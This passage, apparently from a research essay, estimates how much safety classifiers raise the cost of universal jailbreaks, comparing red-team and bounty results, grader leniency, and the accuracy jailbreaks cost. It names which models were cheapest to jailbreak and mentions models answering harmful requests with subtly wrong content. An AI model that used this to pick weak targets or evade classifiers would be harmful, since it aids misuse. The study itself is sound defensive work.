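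The most important result in the study comes from AISI's attack, which cost a few hundred dollars in queries once AISI had developed the method. The method produces many versions of an attack. Zhu and colleagues compared 135 of them and found that the versions that did better against the classifier did not reduce the model's accuracy any more than the others. Better classifiers therefore may not force attackers into longer and more damaging prompts, even though the model tended to lose more accuracy across the 28 jailbreaks when an attack added more text. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on lost capability when they argue that a model is safe.

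That advice is sound, but Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the results carry over to harmful ones. Panfilov and colleagues found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, and that more capable models do this more convincingly. A jailbroken model could therefore do well on an exam and still mislead someone who asked it about weapons.

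### Small losses on a long task

Small losses of accuracy compound, as in Sharma and colleagues' 50-step example. If a project has 20 steps that must all be right, and the person can't tell when an answer is wrong, they have a 36% chance of succeeding with a model that is right 95% of the time. At 80% accuracy, the chance is about 1%. A 16% relative drop in accuracy on each step makes success about 31 times less likely.

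The next table starts from 95% and applies some of the jailbreak taxes that Zhu and colleagues measured. Multiple-choice scores are a poor proxy for how well a model performs the steps of a real project, so only the table's overall pattern is informative.

| Tax per step | Where the figure comes from | Accuracy per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no attack | 95% | 36% |
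| 2% | AISI's attack on Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 93% | 24% |
| 8% | average attack on the same model | 88% | 7% |
| 33% | average attack on Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 0.01% |

Even an 8% tax removes four-fifths of the attacker's chance. With AISI's attack, he keeps two-thirds of it.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer work, in which Opus 4.6 acted as a research agent on 30 biology tasks. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine of the jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with a range from 2% to 76%. The same model had lost much less on single questions. AISI's attack again reduced performance far more, because it interfered with the agent's instructions. The researchers expect an attacker could adapt it to avoid this.

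The 40% figure could be too high or too low. Someone who worked harder on the attacks might preserve more of the agent's ability. But the agent often failed to keep its work hidden under the more complex attacks, and a real monitor would have blocked much of what it did.

The 20-step calculation also underestimates the chance of finishing for anyone who can recognise a mistake and ask again. At 80% accuracy, one retry after each wrong answer raises the success rate per step to 96% and the chance of finishing to 44%, if the second try is independent of the first. That chance is higher than with 95% accuracy and no retries. If the person notices only half the mistakes, it falls to 8%. A jailbreak with a moderate tax may therefore be nearly useless to a novice but good enough for an expert.

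### Whether a non-expert would notice

Novices seem to be poor judges of the answers a model gives them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little experience of the subject. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But when people using AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45%.

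About 83% of the novices with AI access tried to verify what the models gave them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They also didn't make full use of the models' abilities. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI help scored 25%, while the best model working alone scored 49%. No jailbreak had made these models less accurate, so the study doesn't show whether people would spot the errors that an attack introduces. But it suggests that a novice can't be relied on to catch half the mistakes, as in the example above.

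### Whether detailed answers are correct

Automatic graders have a similar weakness. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 answers in which models gave false information instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks.

The grader that Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024 was the most lenient. Under its instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, it scores how convincing and how specific an answer is, and chooses the higher score when in doubt. Neither score depends on whether the answer is correct. Wu and colleagues also rearranged the steps of harmless how-to guides into an order that could not work. The grader changed its verdict on only 1.5% of the guides it had passed before.

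Wu and colleagues built a grader that searches the web to check each step of an answer. They used it to recheck multi-step answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successes. It rejected 22% to 51% of the answers from three of the benchmarks and none from the fourth. These rejections show that the graders' verdicts differ, but they don't prove that the benchmarks were wrong. The new grader also passed 42% of the false answers, as well as some instructions that were accurate but too vague to follow.

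Other researchers have also found that graders overstate how often jailbreaks succeed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked answers by hand in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* and found that a common method using GPT-4 as the grader overstated success rates by 27% on average. In the *JailMeter* (2026) tests, only 53% of the answers that one widely used grader passed were real successes.

Anthropic's rubrics should do better, because a wrong detail often won't match the unguarded model's answers. But if the unguarded model repeats the mistake, it can become a point on the rubric. Counting details also doesn't test whether the steps are in a workable order.

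Correct answers may not be enough for a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models had no safety classifiers, so participants had something close to a jailbroken model, without the effort of finding a jailbreak or the loss in answer quality that one can cause. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

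Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a sizeable benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Newer models may do this less. Sonnet 4 was released a month before the trial, and on every test Zhu and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher under an average attack than Sonnet 4 did without one.

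## The measurements compared: how the cost changed after classifiers arrived

Few of the published measurements account for how accurate a jailbroken model's answers are. The testers also used different attackers, criteria for success and units. The table lists their results roughly by date. Lower bounds are at the 95% level, and "observed" means what one or a few successful searches took.

| Date | System | Attacker | Success bar | Unit | Result | Kind of figure |
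|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | 183 bounty participants | ten of ten | pooled hours | none in 4,720 | lower bound: 1,570 |
| 2024–25 | unnamed leading model, biology | AISI experts | near-unguarded accuracy | expert hours | 10 minutes | observed |
| six months later | second unnamed model, biology | AISI experts | near-unguarded accuracy | expert hours | over 7 | observed |
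| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised classifiers | 339 members of the public | eight of eight, one strategy | pooled hours | one in 3,700 | estimate: 660 to 146,000 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separate classifiers | bounty participants | eight of eight | finder's hours | 27 (mean of four) | observed |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4, whole-exchange classifier | bounty participants | eight of eight | finder's hours | 100 (one finder) | observed |
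| 2025 | Claude Opus 4, cheap screen, then classifier | bounty participants | eight of eight | pooled hours | none in about 5,000 | lower bound: 1,700 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, probe, then classifier | bounty participants | eight of eight | pooled hours | none in 1,736 | lower bound: 580 |
| 2025–26 | OpenAI models, biology | vetted participants | all five or ten | prize dollars | $25,000, later $50,000 | an offer |
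| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's automated search | Anthropic's bounty standard | query dollars | $330 | observed |
| November 2025 | GPT-5, prompt classifier only | AISI's automated search | past that classifier | query dollars | $210 | observed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, hacking | AISI experts | every query supplied | expert hours | 6 | observed |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, hacking | bounty participants | universal | pooled hours | none in 1,000 | lower bound: 330 |
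| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, hacking | AISI experts | long hacking tasks | expert days | partial success after two or more | unfinished search |
| mid-2026 | GPT-5.6, hacking | AISI experts | universal | expert hours | "within hours" | observed |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's random attacks | 54 of 72 in a domain | query dollars | $58 | estimate: 46 to 74 |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI's random attacks | 54 of 72 in a domain | query dollars | $278 | estimate: 180 to 440 |
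| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI's random attacks | 54 of 72 in a domain | query dollars | none in 1,000 attacks | published lower bound: 14,200 |

Only a few of these rows are directly comparable. AISI's two biology times come from the same team and use the same standard for success. Anthropic graded its four later bounties on weapons questions by the same method, and FAR.AI tried the same attacks on all four models it tested. Any other pair of rows differs in at least two ways.

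### Seven hours, 3,700 hours and $330

In 2025, finding a universal jailbreak took seven hours, 27 to 100 hours or 3,700 hours, or cost $330, depending on the test. These figures come from different systems, but a single system could produce all of them. An expert with good tools might need seven hours on average, while a typical member of the public might need 3,700. If most people gave up after 60 to 100 hours, the few who succeeded would report taking about 30 to 50 hours. Someone who had already spent months automating the search could run it for a few hundred dollars.

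If one system did explain all four figures, hardly anyone as skilled as AISI's team can have taken part in Anthropic's public demo. If people who needed seven hours on average per universal jailbreak had contributed 1% of the demo's 3,700 hours, they would have had time to find about five. The chance of their finding one or none would have been about 3%, yet Anthropic accepted only one jailbreak as clearly universal. The other possibility is that the demo was harder to break than the model that took AISI seven hours. AISI doesn't name that model, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

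The next table converts the figures to dollars at $100 an hour. The middle column covers only what the successful attacker spent on the search. The right-hand column adds the hours of people who failed, or the cost of building tools and learning to use them.

| Search | Successful attacker's own cost | With failures, tools or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Random attacks on Grok 4.5 | $58 | $16,058 |
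| AISI's automated search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $330 | $51,330 |
| AISI's experts, second biology model | $700 | $165,700 |
| Bounty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,700 | $150,000 |
| Public demo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,000 | $370,000 |
| Bounty, Claude Opus 4 with the whole-exchange classifier | $10,000 | $200,000 |

Three of the larger figures depend on assumptions about labour: a month to build tools like FAR.AI's, 510 hours for AISI's automated method and the jailbreak it needed for the model itself, and a working year of practice for an AISI expert. The other three use pooled hours, which for the two bounties come from query counts.

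The ranking depends on which costs are included. Opus 4 looks twice as expensive to jailbreak as the demo's system if only the finders' time is counted, but only slightly more than half as expensive if everyone's time is counted. The ratio of the highest figure to the lowest also falls, from about 170 in the middle column to 23 in the right-hand column, because the searches that look cheapest rely most on earlier work.

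The cost depends just as much on what an attacker already has. Someone with AISI's finished program would pay $330 for the queries, while an expert without it could spend $700 on a search by hand. Inventing the program first would cost the expert over 70 times as much as searching by hand. Seven hours of expert work would cost less than the $330 in queries if the expert earned less than about $47 an hour.

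None of these totals includes replacing banned accounts. For the automated search, that could cost more than the queries.

### What each comparison isolates

None of these searches measured pooled hours on a model without classifiers, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the bounties. The 580-hour lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be an increase of at least 580-fold if the same participants had needed one hour without classifiers, and at least 58-fold if they had needed ten. AISI's May 2024 tests suggest that few hours were needed before classifiers, but AISI didn't record the hours.

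Other comparisons give some idea of how much harder jailbreaking became:

| Comparison | Difference | What stayed the same | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, two models released six months apart | about 40-fold in hours | team, domain | model, perhaps company, all safeguards, type of attack |
| AISI, biology against other requests | about 30-fold in hours | team, model | questions, targeted training |
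| Bounty queries with and without classifiers | 28-fold in share answered | model, queries | nothing, but attackers couldn't adapt |
| FAR.AI, strong against weak providers | at least 21-fold (Grok) or 6-fold (Gemini) in how often attacks were universal | attacks, requests, graders | model, company, all safeguards |

The first three differences are similar in size partly by coincidence, because a classifier's effect on a fixed set of prompts doesn't determine how long an expert needs to find a new approach. If the classifier reduces the prompts' success rate 28-fold, an expert may find a new approach in an hour or fail to find one in a year.

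#### The same team over time

AISI's two times for finding a biology jailbreak come closest to measuring how the cost changed. At $100 an hour, the cost of the expert's time rose from about $17 to $700. The difficulty may have risen by more than that, because the team also became more skilled.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of classifiers, because the developers changed several other things. AISI attributes the progress to safety training, real-time monitoring and greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Its example of safety training is OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers.

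Fixing known jailbreaks could account for much of the rise, since a public attack still worked on the first model. It is unclear how long AISI would have needed without that attack, which might have been one hour or six.

#### The same model with and without classifiers

Running the same queries on one model with and without classifiers avoids these problems. In the 2024 bounty's sample, the share of queries that got a passing answer fell from 14% to 0.5% when Sharma and colleagues added classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers must have caused that drop, but participants couldn't revise their queries for this test, so the result doesn't show how much longer a person would need to find a jailbreak.

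AISI's comparison of biology with other requests measures time, but Davies attributes the 30-fold difference to targeted investment in general, which could mean classifiers or extra robustness training.

FAR.AI found a similar contrast in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its red-teamer wrote 231 universal jailbreaks, and none worked in biology, the only domain that Google's API filtered heavily. This is good evidence that filtering helps, although the graders missed more successes in biology than in other domains, and Google may also have trained the model to be more careful about biology.

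OpenAI may have more direct evidence. In an account of its work with AISI, it says it gave the testers unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, and turned off selected safeguards so that they could examine parts of the system separately. It doesn't appear to have published how long each part took to beat.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. A company could randomly assign 20 experts to attack the same model with classifiers either on or off, and time them on the same questions. Each expert would attack only one version, because a jailbreak found on one might work on the other. If the average times were seven hours with classifiers and ten minutes without, the test would take about 72 hours of work, or $7,200 at $100 an hour. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour, it would measure the ratio of the two average times to within a factor of about 2.5 in either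 direction.

#### Strong and weak providers in the same month

Improvements in attackers' skill can't explain the differences between models in FAR.AI's test, because every model faced the same attacks at nearly the same time. FAR.AI did test Gemini two weeks before the others, and it limited Gemini's answers to 8,192 tokens, compared with 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for Claude and GPT. Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shortest limit, so the limit probably didn't affect the ranking.

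The companies differ in many ways, including their models, training, filters and willingness to refuse legitimate requests, which FAR.AI did not measure. Anthropic's comparison of the first two of its later bounty systems controls better for refusals, since Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. But that comparison can't show the effect of introducing classifiers, because both systems had them.

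One company's classifiers also offer limited protection when another company's model is easier to jailbreak. Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker who fails on one model can try another. By their formula, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons questions cost about $102 on Grok 4.5. If Anthropic made Claude ten times as hard to jailbreak, an attacker willing to use Grok would still pay about $102. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so an attacker limited to that method had no cheap model to switch to.

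### Classifiers and other safeguards

Classifiers probably provided most of the protection against jailbreaks in 2024 models. In the bounty sample, refusal training lowered the share of passing answers by only about two percentage points, and the classifiers removed nearly all the remaining passing answers.

That may not be true of newer models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production classifiers and found that it resisted far more jailbreak prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, so Astra hadn't just learned to recognise that attacker's prompts. Astra also did better against attackers that adjusted over several turns. In that test, OpenAI counted a defence as successful only if the model withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

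Astra's answers to biology requests also improved. On the most severe requests in a separate test, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra. For requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful use, it fell from 8.9% to 3%. But the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI got these results by changing the model, not its classifiers.

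How much a classifier adds also depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the model. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model and 5% get past the classifiers. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% get past both, and adding the classifiers cuts successful attacks by a factor of 20. If every attack that beats the classifiers also beats the model, 5% get past both, and the classifiers only halve successful attacks. The same classifier could therefore look much more effective on one model than on another.

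Account bans are even harder to separate from classifiers. A company can ban people for sending harmful prompts only if it detects those prompts, and classifiers do much of the detecting. A classifier that an expert can beat in seven hours might still make the attack expensive by flagging hundreds of failed attempts. The tests in the first table leave out most of this cost, because the companies exempted the testers' accounts or didn't enforce bans as they normally would.

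Restricting access is another safeguard that jailbreak times don't measure. AISI needed six hours to find a universal hacking jailbreak in GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, anyone could already use that model through ChatGPT or the API, while Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group. An outsider would have needed to get access to Mythos before misusing it.

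The evidence suggests that classifiers caused much of the increase in the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the best-defended models of 2025. They plausibly raised the cost tenfold for expert attackers, and possibly 30-fold if training and patches contributed little. The evidence doesn't support a specific multiple for ordinary attackers. For hacking requests, AISI still needed only hours to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which had OpenAI's added classifiers, so either the classifiers raised the cost for experts by less or the cost was very low to begin with.

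The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches a similar but less specific conclusion. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it finds that technical safeguards are improving but people can still get around them, and open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. It also warns that commercial incentives discourage transparency by AI companies. The lack of published hours and results from OpenAI's bounties is one reason the cost for ordinary attackers is so uncertain.

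### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

A figure such as 3,700 hours doesn't show whether a model is safe to release, because that also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these factors in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

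The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots each person's count of answered requests against the time spent. Everyone gets a curve, including people who find nothing, so the method avoids the bias in finder's hours. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

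In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get around identity checks and open another account. None of the measurements in the first table includes this kind of penalty.

The next step is to estimate how the extra time affects misuse. Suppose a novice makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, the novice reaches the same point later:

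p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unguarded model, and p_post is the chance with safeguards. The developer also needs the number of attempts per year, a, the average damage from a success, D, and the distribution of how long people keep trying, f(t). The expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this risk with the guarded model and with no AI model. The difference is the risk that the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that added risk is below a chosen threshold.

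A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of hours matters. Suppose 100 novices try each year. Seventy give up after 30 working days, 25 after 90 and five after 300. Each eight-hour day with an unguarded model adds 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and nobody succeeds without AI. Each novice must first find a universal jailbreak alone, with a constant chance of finding one each hour, and can then use it indefinitely.

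| Average time to find a jailbreak | Where the figure comes from | Expected successes per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no safeguards | 5.9 | none |
| 7 hours | AISI's experts | 5.8 | 1% |
| 50 hours | average winner of Anthropic's demo | 5.2 | 11% |
| 580 hours | lower bound for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 3,700 hours | pooled hours in Anthropic's demo | 0.7 | 89% |

A developer who used the winners' 50 hours would estimate that the safeguards prevented about a tenth of successful attacks. Using the pooled 3,700 hours from the same demo, the developer would estimate nearly nine-tenths. The pooled figure is better if novices work alone and are about as skilled as the demo's participants. Even then, some attackers would get lucky and find a jailbreak early, so some risk remains even if the average search takes longer than anyone is willing to spend.

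The example also shows why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. If none existed and a novice who made one request a day had to spend two extra days getting each answer, expected successes would fall to about two. A one-off search averaging 580 hours would reduce them by less.

Much of this protection disappears if someone publishes a working jailbreak. In the basic model, attempts are independent, but a published jailbreak would help everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend continuing the red-team exercise after release and simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a company that restored its safeguards or restricted access within one month would have acted in time. Companies may not always act that quickly, since OpenAI and Anthropic may have needed as long as three months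 to prepare defences against AISI's automated method.

#### Whether testers resemble attackers

The safety case requires red-teamers to be more competent than novice attackers on average, at least as well equipped, and strongly motivated to succeed. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with proven skill and pay them large sums for breaking the safeguards. The red-teamers would own no shares in the company and would have access to anything a novice could obtain, including other AI models and jailbreaks sold on black markets.

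AISI's experts easily meet the standard for skill, and they had more information about OpenAI's safeguards than an outsider would. Their times probably understate what a novice would need, so using them in a safety case is cautious. It may be too cautious, because the seven-hour figure makes the safeguards in the example look almost worthless. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations like this can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

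Bounty participants are closer to the attackers in the model, but they may be weakly motivated. At $100 an hour, OpenAI's original prize would pay for at most 250 hours of work across all participants. If people stop because the pay is poor, an AI model can look safer than it would be against a more motivated attacker.

Comparing average skill can also mislead, because the most capable person may matter more than the average. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's third bounty system that the participants had missed. If one of those experts had been willing to publish one, the participants' average skill would not have mattered.

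The model also counts only the attacker's time, not money. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. That is enough for the $330 in queries for AISI's search or FAR.AI's bound of $14,200, but not for the assumed $51,330 cost of inventing AISI's method. An attacker who can buy a finished program could therefore skip most of the hours in the model, and a developer would need to include that option separately.

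Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. They argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, the model assumes that novices send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, though a refusal might make some of them give up or change their plans.

OpenAI's published argument about biology safeguards is less quantitative. OpenAI expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help, so frequent refusals and bans should create "meaningful friction". While preparing for more dangerous future models, it found that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers working on six new test tasks. If the misses were independent, five such prompts in a row would get through about one time in a million, but a universal jailbreak makes the misses far from independent.

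The method works best for projects that take weeks and many requests, as OpenAI expects biological weapons projects to. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply when a few answers could cause serious harm, or when an attacker could act before the company responds. Both can be true of hacking.
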